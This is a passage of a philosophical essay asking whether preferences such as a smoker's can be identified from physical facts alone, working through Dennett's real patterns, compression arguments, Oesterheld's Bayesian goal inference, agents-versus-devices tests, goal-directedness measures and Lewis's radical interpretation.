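Dennett also shows that a process can produce a pattern without containing it. For a second set of frames, he scattered black dots most thickly around five positions. He then repeatedly placed a slit three dots high at random and gave all the dots in it the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although no step in the procedure draws a bar. He is arguing against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we find in people's behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain. For Dennett, a preference can be a real pattern in what Paula does even if no part of her brain stores the sentence "smoking is better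 than abstaining". He accepts that brains may contain such structures, but regards whether they do as a separate empirical question.

In a footnote, Dennett denies that this leaves beliefs with no causal power. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what the sign means affects the crowd more than changing its colour or lettering. He argues that finding a predictive pattern of this sort is finding a cause, because we can vary one thing and see the other change. By this standard, "she smoked because she prefers smoking" can be a real explanation, but only if we could use the preference to predict what happens when circumstances change, which we can't do from the figure of 0.8 alone.

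### A chess player made of cells

Dennett's most ambitious example is in the Game of Life. One arrangement of five living cells, the glider, reappears after four steps with the same shape, slightly further along a diagonal. Each cell has a fixed position, so nothing moves at the level of cells. One level up, gliders travel across the grid, and another arrangement, the eater, destroys gliders that run into it. Generalizations at this level have exceptions, because stray debris can wreck a glider or an eater.

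Enough gliders and eaters can form a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, estimated that a version able to copy itself would take about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. Such a machine could play chess against itself. An observer who didn't know what it was could predict its future perfectly by applying the neighbour-counting rule to every cell. If the observer guessed that it was playing chess, they could work out which streams of gliders stand for which moves, look for White's best move, and predict the next stream. This method is less reliable, because the program may play badly, but it takes vastly less effort.

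The saving Dennett calls stupendous is in prediction: the chess description lets someone predict the next move from much less data and with much less calculation. It doesn't shorten an exact record, because the neighbour-counting rule and the first frame already yield the whole history, and no account of the chess game reproduces every cell. *Real Patterns* doesn't clearly separate easier prediction from a shorter exact record, but an account of preference has to, because the two give different results.

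### Counting Paula's evenings

The length of a record is the easier of the two to measure. With one bit for each evening, 1 for smoking and 0 for abstaining, Paula's 100 evenings take 100 bits. A list of exceptions in the style of Dennett's frames ("smokes every evening except the 4th, the 9th…") is longer. Picking out one evening from 100 takes 7 bits, so the 20 exceptions take 140 bits.

A better code gives short labels to common events. Take the evenings in pairs. If the evenings are independent, she smokes on both evenings of a pair 64 per cent of the time, and that outcome can have a label of one bit. Smoking and then abstaining happens 16 per cent of the time and gets two bits, while the other two outcomes get three bits each. The average is 1.56 bits per pair, or 78 bits for the whole record. Longer blocks do better still, up to a limit. The best possible code spends −log₂ p bits on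 an event of probability p, which is 0.32 bits for an evening with cigarettes and 2.32 bits for one without:

80 × 0.32 + 20 × 2.32 ≈ 72 bits

The receiver also has to know the rule. Saying how many of the 100 evenings she smoked on takes another 7 bits, since there are 101 possible answers. That makes 79 bits and a saving of 21. This total leaves out the explanation, in physical terms, of what counts as an evening and what counts as smoking, which would take far more than 21 bits. On a longer record, the saving grows while the explanation stays the same length, so the saving eventually exceeds it.

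By Dennett's standard, then, Paula's habit is a real pattern. But a biased coin that lands heads 80 times out of 100 gives exactly the same figures, and the alternating row of three cells in the Game of Life compresses much further, because "horizontal, vertical, repeat" describes a record of any length. So we can't identify agents by how well records of their behavior compress.

A looser standard does not help. Dennett points out that we often don't care which dots are wrong and want to transmit only "bars, with 25 per cent noise". The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a later collection of his essays, notes that randomness becomes very easy to compress once the aim is to reproduce its statistics rather than a particular record. One can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. Under this standard, all that remains of Paula's pattern is the number 0.8, which is the same for the coin.

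The coin lacks a variety of behaviour that only a preference ties together. Suppose that Paula gets twenty different chances to smoke less, once each. They include the pill, a course of hypnosis, a neighbour who will take her spare packets and a route home that avoids the shop. She takes 18 of them. Each situation is new, so no earlier frequency applies to it, and recording her responses separately takes 20 bits. Given the single statement that she wants to smoke less and acts accordingly nine times out of ten, recording them takes 9.4 bits. The statement itself also takes some bits, but it saves more with every new chance. Nora turns down all twenty, and a different statement shortens her record. A wish to please whoever is offering would predict Paula's behaviour less well, because nobody offers her the route home.

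In the two smokers' case, this improves on counting decisions about decisions. It gives a physical reason for treating the pill, the hypnosis and the neighbour as evidence of one wish, which is that doing so makes the description shorter. But a wish to smoke less is not in itself a wish about her own cravings, because she could want to smoke less purely for the sake of her lungs.

Even when behaviour is varied, a preference has to summarise it better than descriptions that mention no preferences. A ball released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom by one of countless routes, so "it wants to be at the bottom" summarises many observations. But the law of gravity does too, and it also gives the ball's speed. Formal measures of agency attempt to make this comparison exact. No known physical rule of similar length summarises Paula's behaviour as well as her preference does. This could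 be a fact about Paula or a result of how little we know.

### A predictor that needs no preferences

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the position of every particle and all the laws of nature and can calculate the entire future. Dennett credits Robert Nozick with turning this into an objection. If Martians with such powers came to Earth, they could predict the stock market's closing figures days in advance without the idea of a broker, a sale or a wish to make money. They could predict our behavior without attributing preferences to us, as an engineer can with a thermostat. Preferences would then seem to exist only for observers as limited as we are.

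Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone. But he could have dialled with the other hand or sent a colleague, and the effect on the market would have been the same. The Martians could calculate each of these variations too, but they could not say what the variations have in common without a category such as "ordering 500 shares", which describes the scene at a higher level.

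In another of Dennett's examples, a human and a Martian compete at prediction. Both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, telling someone dear to her to pick up a bottle of wine on the way home with the boss. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating many other events, such as the car braking to avoid a collision five miles away. A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford pointed out that the Martian could also calculate what the human would predict. Dennett agreed, but said the Martian would still be baffled by how a creature with so little information had got the answer right.

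This reply does not depend on our limitations. A few seconds of conversation carry information about where a car will be an hour later, whatever the traffic does in between, and faster calculation would not change that correlation. Perfect physical knowledge makes preferences unnecessary for prediction, but it does not make statements about them false. The same is true of many things besides minds, such as liquids and waves, which the Martians would not need either. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, applies Dennett's idea to the way physicists describe the same matter as particles at one scale and as a continuous substance at another. He concludes that real patterns explain only part of how such descriptions fit together.

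The objection still has some force in practice. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, an essay on how machines might learn human values, argues that values appear only within a narrow range of levels of description, more abstract than biology but less abstract than population statistics. A system trained only to predict people accurately will tend to move below that range as its resources grow, and it may then predict everything Paula does without representing what she wants.

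One commenter on the essay replied that human brains also encode the world differently from one another, yet travellers can learn what foreigners value. He also thought that lower-level knowledge would do no harm if the system could express values in terms of it. The author answered that the level at which a preference is described affects how it extends to new cases. Today, wanting to be healthy and wanting one's organs to be in a certain state lead to much the same choices. But if people could replace their organs with machines, someone who wants to be healthy might accept, while someone who wants their organs to be in a certain state would refuse.

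### Rocks and walls

A second objection arises because a coarse-graining may group physical states in any way. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of the word-processing program WordStar. If a wall can implement any program, it can implement an agent with any preferences.

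The trick is easy to perform on a stone in Paula's garden. The stone's exact physical state is never the same on two evenings, because its atoms are always moving. We can label its states on the 80 evenings when Paula smoked "smoking" and its states on the other 20 evenings "abstaining". Under this coarse-graining, the stone matches Paula's behaviour on every evening.

But all the information about Paula is in the list. Whoever writes it has to copy her record one evening at a time and also specify 100 exact states of the stone, so the list is much longer than the record it was supposed to explain. Calling a frame "F" has the same flaw, because the description is short only if the length of the code isn't counted. On Millhouse's (2021) account, a physical system is a good instance of a pattern if a short program can interpret it, that is, take the system's physical states and return the matching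 states of the pattern. He intends this to keep the flexibility of Dennett's idea while making a stronger claim that the patterns are real. Suñé and Martínez also base a criterion on program length, using conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data when given another.

Searle might reply that a wall has enough molecules for even a short program to find the right pattern somewhere, but this is very unlikely. There are fewer than 2⁸⁰ programs shorter than 80 bits, so they can extract fewer than 2⁸⁰ different records from the wall. Since 100 fair coin tosses have 2¹⁰⁰ possible records, the chance that any of those programs yields a given random record is less than one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, however large the wall is.

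The stone's list also fails at prediction. It has no entry for the 101st evening, because nobody can add one until Paula has smoked or abstained. An observer of the chess player in the Game of Life, by contrast, can fix the translation between gliders and moves early in the game and then use it for all later moves. Philosophers who work with implementation maps also require the map to hold for inputs the system never received.

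These replies refute the claim that every object has every preference, but the choice of interpretation is still not completely neutral, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the stone's list is a single built-in command. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length of the shortest program for a record by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, so the choice of language matters less as the record grows. With only 100 evenings, the difference could easily exceed the 21 bits that Paula's habit saves.

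Longer and more varied records can also rule out more alternative interpretations of a system's states. Dennett notes that the inner workings of a thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little ties its states to temperature. If we add a camera, knowledge of geography and the ability to order fuel, fewer and fewer other uses fit. He compares this to the computer scientist John McCarthy's observation that the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated solutions.

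Dennett allows that more than one interpretation may be left. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella in different ways and bet on what she will do. Both do far better than chance, and each dismisses his own failures as noise. They disagree about whether she will take her own life. Dennett argues that even if Brown turns out to be right, this need not show that he understood her better, because Jones may have been right in just as many of their disagreements. In such a case, there are two real patterns in what Ella does, and there is no further fact about which of them contains her real beliefs and desires.

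## Preferences as the goal that best explains a physical structure

Brown and Jones had no common scale for comparing their interpretations of Ella, but probability theory provides one. We can treat each interpretation as a hypothesis about what a system is trying to achieve and calculate how strongly the evidence supports it. We can also include the hypothesis that the system isn't trying to achieve anything. Oesterheld uses this idea to derive a utility function from a bare arrangement of cells.

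### Reasoning back from a structure to a goal

Oesterheld first considers how we would study a very odd organism. We might put it into different environments and see what it does to them. If some quantity rises wherever the organism goes, raising that quantity may be one of its goals. But disorder increases almost everywhere even without the organism, so its increase is poor evidence that the organism wants it. We would also doubt from the start any goals that are very complicated or suspiciously specific.

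Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis in the light of data, allows for both of these points. Here the data are that a structure, str, exists at time step i, which Oesterheld writes as str@i. The hypothesis is a utility function u over histories of the world:

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i)

The terms on the right have the following meanings.

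- P(u), the prior, is the plausibility of the goal before we look at the structure. Oesterheld suggests a prior devised by Ray Solomonoff, under which a utility function is less probable the longer the program needed to describe it.
- P(str@i | u), the likelihood, is the chance that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked this structure for step i.
- P(str@i) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all utility functions. Dividing by it makes the final probabilities, the posteriors, add up to 1.

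Oesterheld accepts that a purely physical world contains only the structure and no "true intentions" behind it, which makes it unclear what the probability of a goal could mean. He therefore equates "u is the goal of this structure" with "someone chose this structure in order to maximise u". The second statement describes a process that could have produced the data, as a statistical model should. A thermostat had a designer who wanted a steady temperature, but Paula's chooser is imaginary, since nobody picked the cells.

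### Four structures and three goals

Suppose a small patch of cells can hold any of four structures, and we find structure A there. We consider three goals. The first is indifference, a constant utility function that rates all histories equally. The second, u1, is one that A serves well, such as keeping a nearby cell alive. The third is to increase disorder, which all four structures do equally well.

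A chooser who is indifferent, or who wants disorder, has no reason to favour any of the four structures and so picks A a quarter of the time. A chooser who wants u1 picks A 70 per cent of the time and otherwise picks another structure by mistake.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of A | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.37 |
| u1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
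| Increase disorder | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.22 |

The products add up to 0.34, and dividing each by this sum gives the posteriors. Finding A doubles the probability of u1. Disorder becomes less probable even though A increases disorder, because the other three structures would have increased it just as much. For any goal, the likelihoods of the four structures add up to 1, so a goal that every structure serves equally well can't make any one of them likely.

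Any structure we could have found would have been as likely under indifference as under disorder, so finding this one leaves the odds between the two goals at their prior value of 5 to 3.

The prior also affects the ranking of u1. If we had judged u1 to be a little more contrived and assigned prior probabilities of 0.6 to indifference, 0.1 to u1 and 0.3 to disorder, the posteriors would be 0.51, 0.24 and 0.25, and u1 would rank last. Oesterheld acknowledges that the prior is ultimately subjective. Solomonoff's version replaces personal judgment with program length, which still depends on the choice of programming language.

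The result also depends on the chooser's competence. A chooser who never makes mistakes would always pick A when aiming at u1, which raises the posterior of u1 to 0.5. One who picks at random would leave it at 0.2. But philosophers disagree about what a perfectly competent chooser would do. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. Causal decision theorists say she should take both boxes, since the money is already in place. Evidential decision theorists say she should take only the closed box, since people who do so tend to be rich. They therefore disagree about whether taking only the closed box is a competent way to pursue money or a mistake. Oesterheld says that specifying the likelihood seems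 to require resolving this dispute.

### Adding up every structure

Oesterheld also uses the posteriors as weights, defining the welfare of a structure in a history h as the sum of P(u | str@i) × u(h) over all utility functions u. Suppose that one history has a utility of 1 under u1 and 0 under disorder, that another has 0 under u1 and 1 under disorder, and that indifference always contributes 0. The welfare of A is then 0.41 in the first history and 0.22 in the second.

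Oesterheld calculates the total welfare of a world by adding up the welfare of every structure at every time step. He doesn't need a list of agents, because he expects meaningless structures to have high posteriors only for constant utility functions, which don't affect comparisons between histories. The sum would include a boulder, for example, but the boulder would have almost no influence on those comparisons.

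Adding up utilities raises the old problem of how to compare them between people, because the functions u and 2u represent the same preferences but 2u counts twice as much in the sum. Oesterheld notes this problem but does not try to solve it. The sum also has infinitely many terms, so it may not converge, and its value may depend on their order. He therefore suggests comparing two histories by adding up the differences between their terms.

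Structures also overlap, which causes a problem the paper does not discuss. Every finite set of cells counts as a structure, including Paula, Paula without her left thumb, and Paula plus part of her armchair. Suppose 20 cells next to structure A have no effect on any of our three goals. A chooser would fill them at random, which divides all three likelihoods by 2²⁰ and leaves the posteriors unchanged. We can add any selection of those 20 cells to A, so u1 has a posterior of 0.41 for 2²⁰ (about a million) structures, and the total counts what looks like one agent about a million times.

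Someone who only wants to find preferences can drop the total, but will still find that Paula-with-armchair wants whatever Paula wants. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) notes that fuzzy boundaries make agents hard to detect in general, especially where one system is nested inside another.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, treats an agent as a program instead of a set of cells. Her theory is called infra-Bayesian physicalism, where "infra-Bayesian" refers to her use of sets of probability distributions where ordinary Bayesians use a single one. In this theory, a hypothesis covers both the physical world and the outputs of programs, and how it links the two determines which programs the world is running. Adding part of an armchair to Paula then need not add another agent, because the program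 is the same.

Kosoy's PreDCA is a proposal for an AI that would find the agents whose actions led to its own existence, identify its user among them, and pursue that user's goals. To infer an agent's goals, it divides each goal's simplicity prior by the share of random policies that would serve the goal at least as well as the agent's own policy does. When we apply this rule to the four structures, the weights of indifference and disorder stay at 0.5 and 0.3, because all four structures serve them equally and the share is 1. If none of the other three serves u1 as well as A does, the share is a quarter, and the weight of u1 rises from 0.2 to 0.8, which is half of the new total. This rule doesn't require us to say how often a chooser makes mistakes, but its answer still depends on the prior and on how we draw the random policies.

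### What the chooser wanted and what Paula wants

An imagined chooser's goal can differ from the goal of the thing chosen. For example, someone who wanted Paula to have many descendants might well have chosen much of her anatomy, whether or not she wants children.

Oesterheld's formula also tends to fail to separate what someone wants from what they can do. A paralysed man may long to walk, but a chooser who wanted him to walk would have picked a body that can, so his actual body is very unlikely under that goal. The same problem arises with Paula's wish to be rid of her craving. A chooser who wanted her to be free of cravings would be unlikely to pick a brain that craves nicotine most evenings, so the formula gives little weight to her struggle against the craving.

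One could improve the formula by comparing Paula only with structures that share her abilities and cravings. But then someone has to decide which of her physical features count as abilities and cravings and which express her goals, and neither the cells nor the update rule determines this.

Oesterheld's construction is also incomputable, because no algorithm can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly and the sum runs over all possible utility functions. He says that nobody can apply the formula as it stands, even to a simulated cellular automaton, and that this makes it hard to check for absurd results, such as trivial agents whose trivial preferences dominate the total.

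Approximations can still work when there are few possible goals. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) applies Bayes' theorem to an actor's recorded movements. A goal becomes more probable if the movements receive a high reward under it, and less probable if most other movements would too. The second adjustment also lowers the probability of disorder as a goal in the four-structure example, but it is difficult to calculate, so the method fits an approximate posterior.

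### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made the comparison computable by using a much smaller world. They also asked whether a goal is the best explanation of a system's behaviour at all, which has to be settled before asking which goal it has. They call a system a device when we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when we describe it by what it is trying to maximise. A falling stone is well described as a device, for the same reason as the ball in the bowl. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple. A program that plays Go well is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its numerical weights.

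Their test system is a triangle on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses are rules that pick the next move from just two facts, the triangle's last move and what is in the cell in front of it. There are 24 combinations of these facts and four possible moves, which gives 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, rules. The agent hypotheses are that the triangle wants to reach one particular balloon, takes a best step towards it most of the time, and sometimes makes a mistake. Orseau and colleagues average over all the devices, including unreliable ones, to get the probability M_d that a device would have moved as the triangle did. They average over goals and error rates to get M_g, the corresponding probability for an agent. With even odds at the start, Bayes' theorem gives:

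P(agent | path) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

They report each probability as a negative natural logarithm, so lower numbers mean a better explanation.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
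| Heads for magenta, then turns towards green | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the straight path, the odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1. A simple rule of the form "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains the path of the triangle that turns at walls. Given that rule, the triangle no longer appears to have a goal, although a human observer might at first say that it wants to avoid walls. Here Orseau and colleagues' method gives the answer most people would expect.

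For the random path, the method gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device, although neither explanation is good. The method has this limitation because its formula only compares the two explanations, so it can give a high probability to a poor one.

For the path that changes direction, the triangle's classification depends on the hypotheses that the observer allows. The agent score of 30.3 assumes that agents sometimes change their goals. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, the score for exactly the same moves is 92.1, and the observer classifies the triangle as a device.

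This dependence remains even with the most general hypotheses. If devices include every computable rule, some of them are programs that calculate what an agent with a given goal would do. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of such a program, so the agent explanation can win only by a limited margin, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising slow programs, but then everything may look like an agent, because the penalty does not count the calculations their agents need for planning. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal's description. This may be reasonable, but the adjustment is chosen to get sensible answers and does not follow from physics.

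### Every behaviour is optimal for something

Both methods search for a goal that makes a system's behaviour look rational. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) examine how much such a search could establish. They describe a system by its inputs and outputs alone and pair it with a "teleo-environment", an imaginary world in which some event counts as success. The system's behaviour counts as rational if it maximises the chance of at least one success in that world. The imaginary world need not resemble the real one, because it also represents the system's beliefs. For example, Sam, who ate wasabi believing it was avocado, acted sensibly for a world in which it was avocado.

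Every system is optimal for some teleo-environment, such as one where all behaviours succeed equally often. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that a system is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic system, we can imagine a world where any departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. A stone that always falls is uniquely optimal in a world where success requires falling. A system that acts at random can't be uniquely optimal, because its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, each of which would be optimal if the mixture were.

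The condition therefore accepts a stone but rejects Paula if she smokes each evening with probability 0.8 and nothing else affects her choice. This result can change if the agent has limited memory. McGregor and colleagues discuss a driver who wants to take the second exit on a motorway but can't remember whether she has passed any exits. If she drives on with probability p at each exit, she succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5. Similarly, suppose Paula has no memory and wants to smoke on the first four evenings and abstain on the fifth. If she smokes with probability p each evening, she succeeds with probability p⁴(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.8. Her behaviour is therefore optimal for this goal, even though nobody would believe she has it.

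McGregor and colleagues also show that the beliefs we attribute to an agent can depend on its goal. Suppose that after its first move, an agent has a 90 per cent chance of having succeeded and being in room X. Otherwise, it has not yet succeeded and is in room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. One action would bring another success in X, and a different action would bring a first success in Y. Since only the first success counts towards its goal, the agent should act as if it were in Y. An observer could describe it as certain that it is in Y, although applying Bayes' theorem to what it has seen would show that it is probably in X.

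These results call into question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from other systems in principle, and McGregor and colleagues present them as a challenge for Orseau and colleagues. The challenge does not refute a method that uses a prior. "Anything but falling would be a disaster" is a possible goal for a stone, but describing that goal requires describing the stone's whole behaviour, so the description is no shorter than one of the behaviour alone. The results show that distinguishing agents from other systems depends heavily on the prior, or on some other standard for good explanations. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to judge which attributions are better than others, and suspect that the answer lies in limits on an agent's resources.

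Their framework covers only external behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) adds a condition on a system's internal states. POMDPs are decision problems in which an agent can't see the full state of its world. To count as an agent solving one, a system must have internal states that we can consistently interpret as beliefs about what it can't see, and its actions must be optimal given those beliefs.

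### How much a goal predicts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In their main example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has three steps.

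1. For every level of success that the mouse could have at getting cheese, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except its goal and its competence.
2. Choose the level that best predicts the actual mouse. Here it is the one that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
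3. Subtract the figure for guessing, ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The result is 0.19.

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. One that always turns left is perfectly regular but scores 0, because it gets the cheese only half the time. Here MEG does better than counting frequencies. It also avoids some of the problems with Oesterheld's chooser, since it fits the level of competence to the data and gives the same result for u and 2u. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal that it can't affect, so a boulder on the Moon scores 0 for any goal about the weather in London.

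Paula smokes on 80 per cent of evenings, so if we take the cigarette itself as her goal, she also scores 0.19 for each evening. Her total over 100 evenings is 19.3, or 28 bits, exactly what an ideal code saves on her record before we count the bits needed to state the rule. The biased coin would score the same if we called each toss a decision and heads its goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn about such cases, noting that with a wide enough choice of utility functions, every deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They avoid this by measuring goals in terms of something other than the actions, such as where the cheese ends up. Someone therefore has to choose which variables are decisions and which are possible goals, and Oesterheld's cells are not labelled as either.

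MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent tries to reach a corner without stepping off a cliff while the wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell, as it should. They then enlarged the goal so that reaching any of two, three or four squares counted as success. The agent's score for this true goal fell as the goal grew, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying. But when they searched for the utility function with the highest score, that score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and so looked strongly directed at those alone. A narrower goal therefore scored higher on MEG than the one the agent actually had.

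This approach can also treat a means as an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high on goal-directedness towards that step as towards the outcome. If Paula's visits to the shop can affect her smoking only through the packet in her bag, they score at least as high for the packet as for smoking, though few people would say that she likes the packet for its own sake.

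Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that problems of this sort have no general solution. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might not want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. We can keep adding conditions to the description of a goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to decide which conditions belong to it. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, and that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits a system.

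Some of their other objections are weaker. One is that if the maze contains no cheese, all behaviour is equally good for getting it, so wandering looks the same as searching. Another involves a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. If the utility depends only on where the mouse ends up, MEG is 0 in both cases, which is a sensible way to record the lack of evidence. MacDermott and colleagues would agree that this does not show the mouse has no interest in cheese. The objection about what counts as the same goal remains, because the score depends on how finely we describe the outcomes.

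Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss a later method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that would help with the case of the paralysed man. It uses controlled tests to estimate what a system can do, then compares the system's behaviour with the best those abilities allow. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers have used a measure of this type to show that goal-directedness in language models is distinct from performance. To apply the method to Paula, we would still have to decide whether her craving limits her abilities or is one of her preferences.

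### When no fact settles the answer

More data can't separate two goals that always lead to the same behaviour. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) quantifies this limit. If a hundred goals produce only two observable behaviours, watching the agent can reveal at most one bit about its goal. Picking out one of a hundred equally likely goals takes about 6.6 bits, so on average at least 5.6 bits remain unknown. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* adds that experiments can in principle identify a goal, but only under the strong assumptions that the observer sees everything and can design new environments, and that the agent maximises its utility perfectly in all of them.

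In Oesterheld's view, Paula has no definite utility function that her behaviour reveals incompletely. The phrase "expected utility" usually suggests that an actual utility exists and that we are unsure what it is, but he says there is none in his case. We only imagine a real utility function and use Bayesian inference to look for it. Since the structure is all that exists, he considers the expected utility "as actual as possible".

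This makes the figure of 0.41 hard to interpret. We can check forecasts of a 41 per cent chance of rain over many days, because each day it either rains or doesn't. If no fact makes it true that structure A wants u1, we can't check the figure in this way. It is better understood as a measure of how well u1 explains A, given a prior and a theory of choice. Two observers with different priors can then give different figures without either making a mistake, much as Brown and Jones could with Ella. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a similar doubt about language models. We can be fairly sure that a dog wants food, so we can infer its beliefs from its actions, but we are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs.

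The methods can still distinguish the two smokers if we specify which goal to test. A utility function over whole histories can depend on what happens inside Paula's head, so "Paula has no craving" is a possible goal. We treat taking the pill as the decision and the craving as the outcome. Paula takes the pill 9 times out of 10 and scores 0.37 on MEG for being free of the craving. Nora never takes it and scores 0.69, because MEG is as high for always avoiding an outcome as for always achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version that is negative for systems that do worse than chance, which would give Nora −0.69 and rank her below Paula, as it should.

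But a wish to please whoever offers the pill could also score 0.37, so we would still need other evidence, such as her route home. Even if only her craving could explain the score, we could not learn from it what the craving is, or whether anything in her brain represents her wish to be rid of it.

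## Preferences as causal roles inside the brain or machine

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind identify a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. On this view, a craving for nicotine is whatever state in Paula arises some hours after her last cigarette, draws her thoughts to smoking, and moves her hand towards the packet if she believes there are cigarettes in it. The state might consist of signals between nerve cells or voltages in a chip. Either way, it is a physical state with effects, so unlike the figure of 0.8, it can explain why she lit a cigarette last night.

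This description of the role uses the word "believes". A belief also needs a causal role, and any account of that role will mention what the believer wants. We therefore can't identify beliefs and desires one at a time, and have to find a whole set that fits together.

### Lewis on interpreting Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) sets the task of working out what a man called Karl believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean, given P, the complete physical truth about him. P includes the mass and charge of every particle in his body, the light and sound that reach him, the forces he exerts and his whole physical history. It also includes causal facts, such as what would have happened if some part of him had been in a different state.

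Lewis asks how, and how completely, the physical facts determine the mental facts, not how an investigator could discover the mental facts. He assumes that two people who match in every physical respect can't differ in what they want.

The rules for getting from P to Karl's mind come from common sense. Everybody knows roughly how beliefs and desires relate to each other, to what people perceive and to what they do. Lewis thinks these platitudes implicitly define "belief" and "desire", so a set of states counts as Karl's beliefs and desires if it more or less fits them. The claim that nearly every human has such a set is then empirical. Lewis keeps scientific discoveries out of the rules because he thinks including them would change what the two words mean.

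He lists six principles, two of which are the main constraints on Karl's desires. The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for his movements. If his arm goes up, raising it should have had the highest expected utility of anything he could have done at that moment. P records these movements in physical terms, such as fingers following a certain path with a certain force, because saying that Karl signed a cheque would already interpret him.

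The Principle of Charity requires Karl to believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire. We can judge this only by our own lights, so a crude version would make his beliefs and desires the same as ours wherever possible. Lewis's improved version allows for differences in experience. It has two parts:

- One way of learning from evidence should lead roughly to our beliefs, given our evidence, and roughly to Karl's, given his.
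- One set of basic values should lead roughly to our desires, given our beliefs, and roughly to Karl's, given his.

The word "roughly" leaves room for Karl's upbringing, which may have taught him to like raw eel.

Suppose that Paula reaches for a packet on the table, and that the effort has a disutility of 1. On one interpretation, she is 95 per cent sure that the packet contains cigarettes and values a cigarette at 10. Reaching then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5, against 0 for sitting still. On a rival interpretation, she is indifferent to cigarettes, is 95 per cent sure that the packet contains mints, and values a mint at 10. Reaching again has an expected utility of 8.5, so the Rationalization Principle can't separate the two interpretations. Charity can, because P includes the fact that she has already taken 19 cigarettes out of this packet, and anyone who learns from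 experience in roughly our way would expect the next item to be a cigarette too.

Lewis's other four principles connect these attitudes to language. For instance, Karl and the people he talks to should generally try to speak truthfully. But Lewis prefers to settle Karl's attitudes before the meanings of his words, so at first he treats speech as just another kind of movement. When Paula says that she would like to give up smoking, we have to explain why her lips and lungs moved that way, and we can't yet take her word that she wants to quit. Lewis contrasts this with a method he bases on Donald Davidson's work, which begins with the sentences Karl believes. Lewis thinks that method relies too heavily on language.

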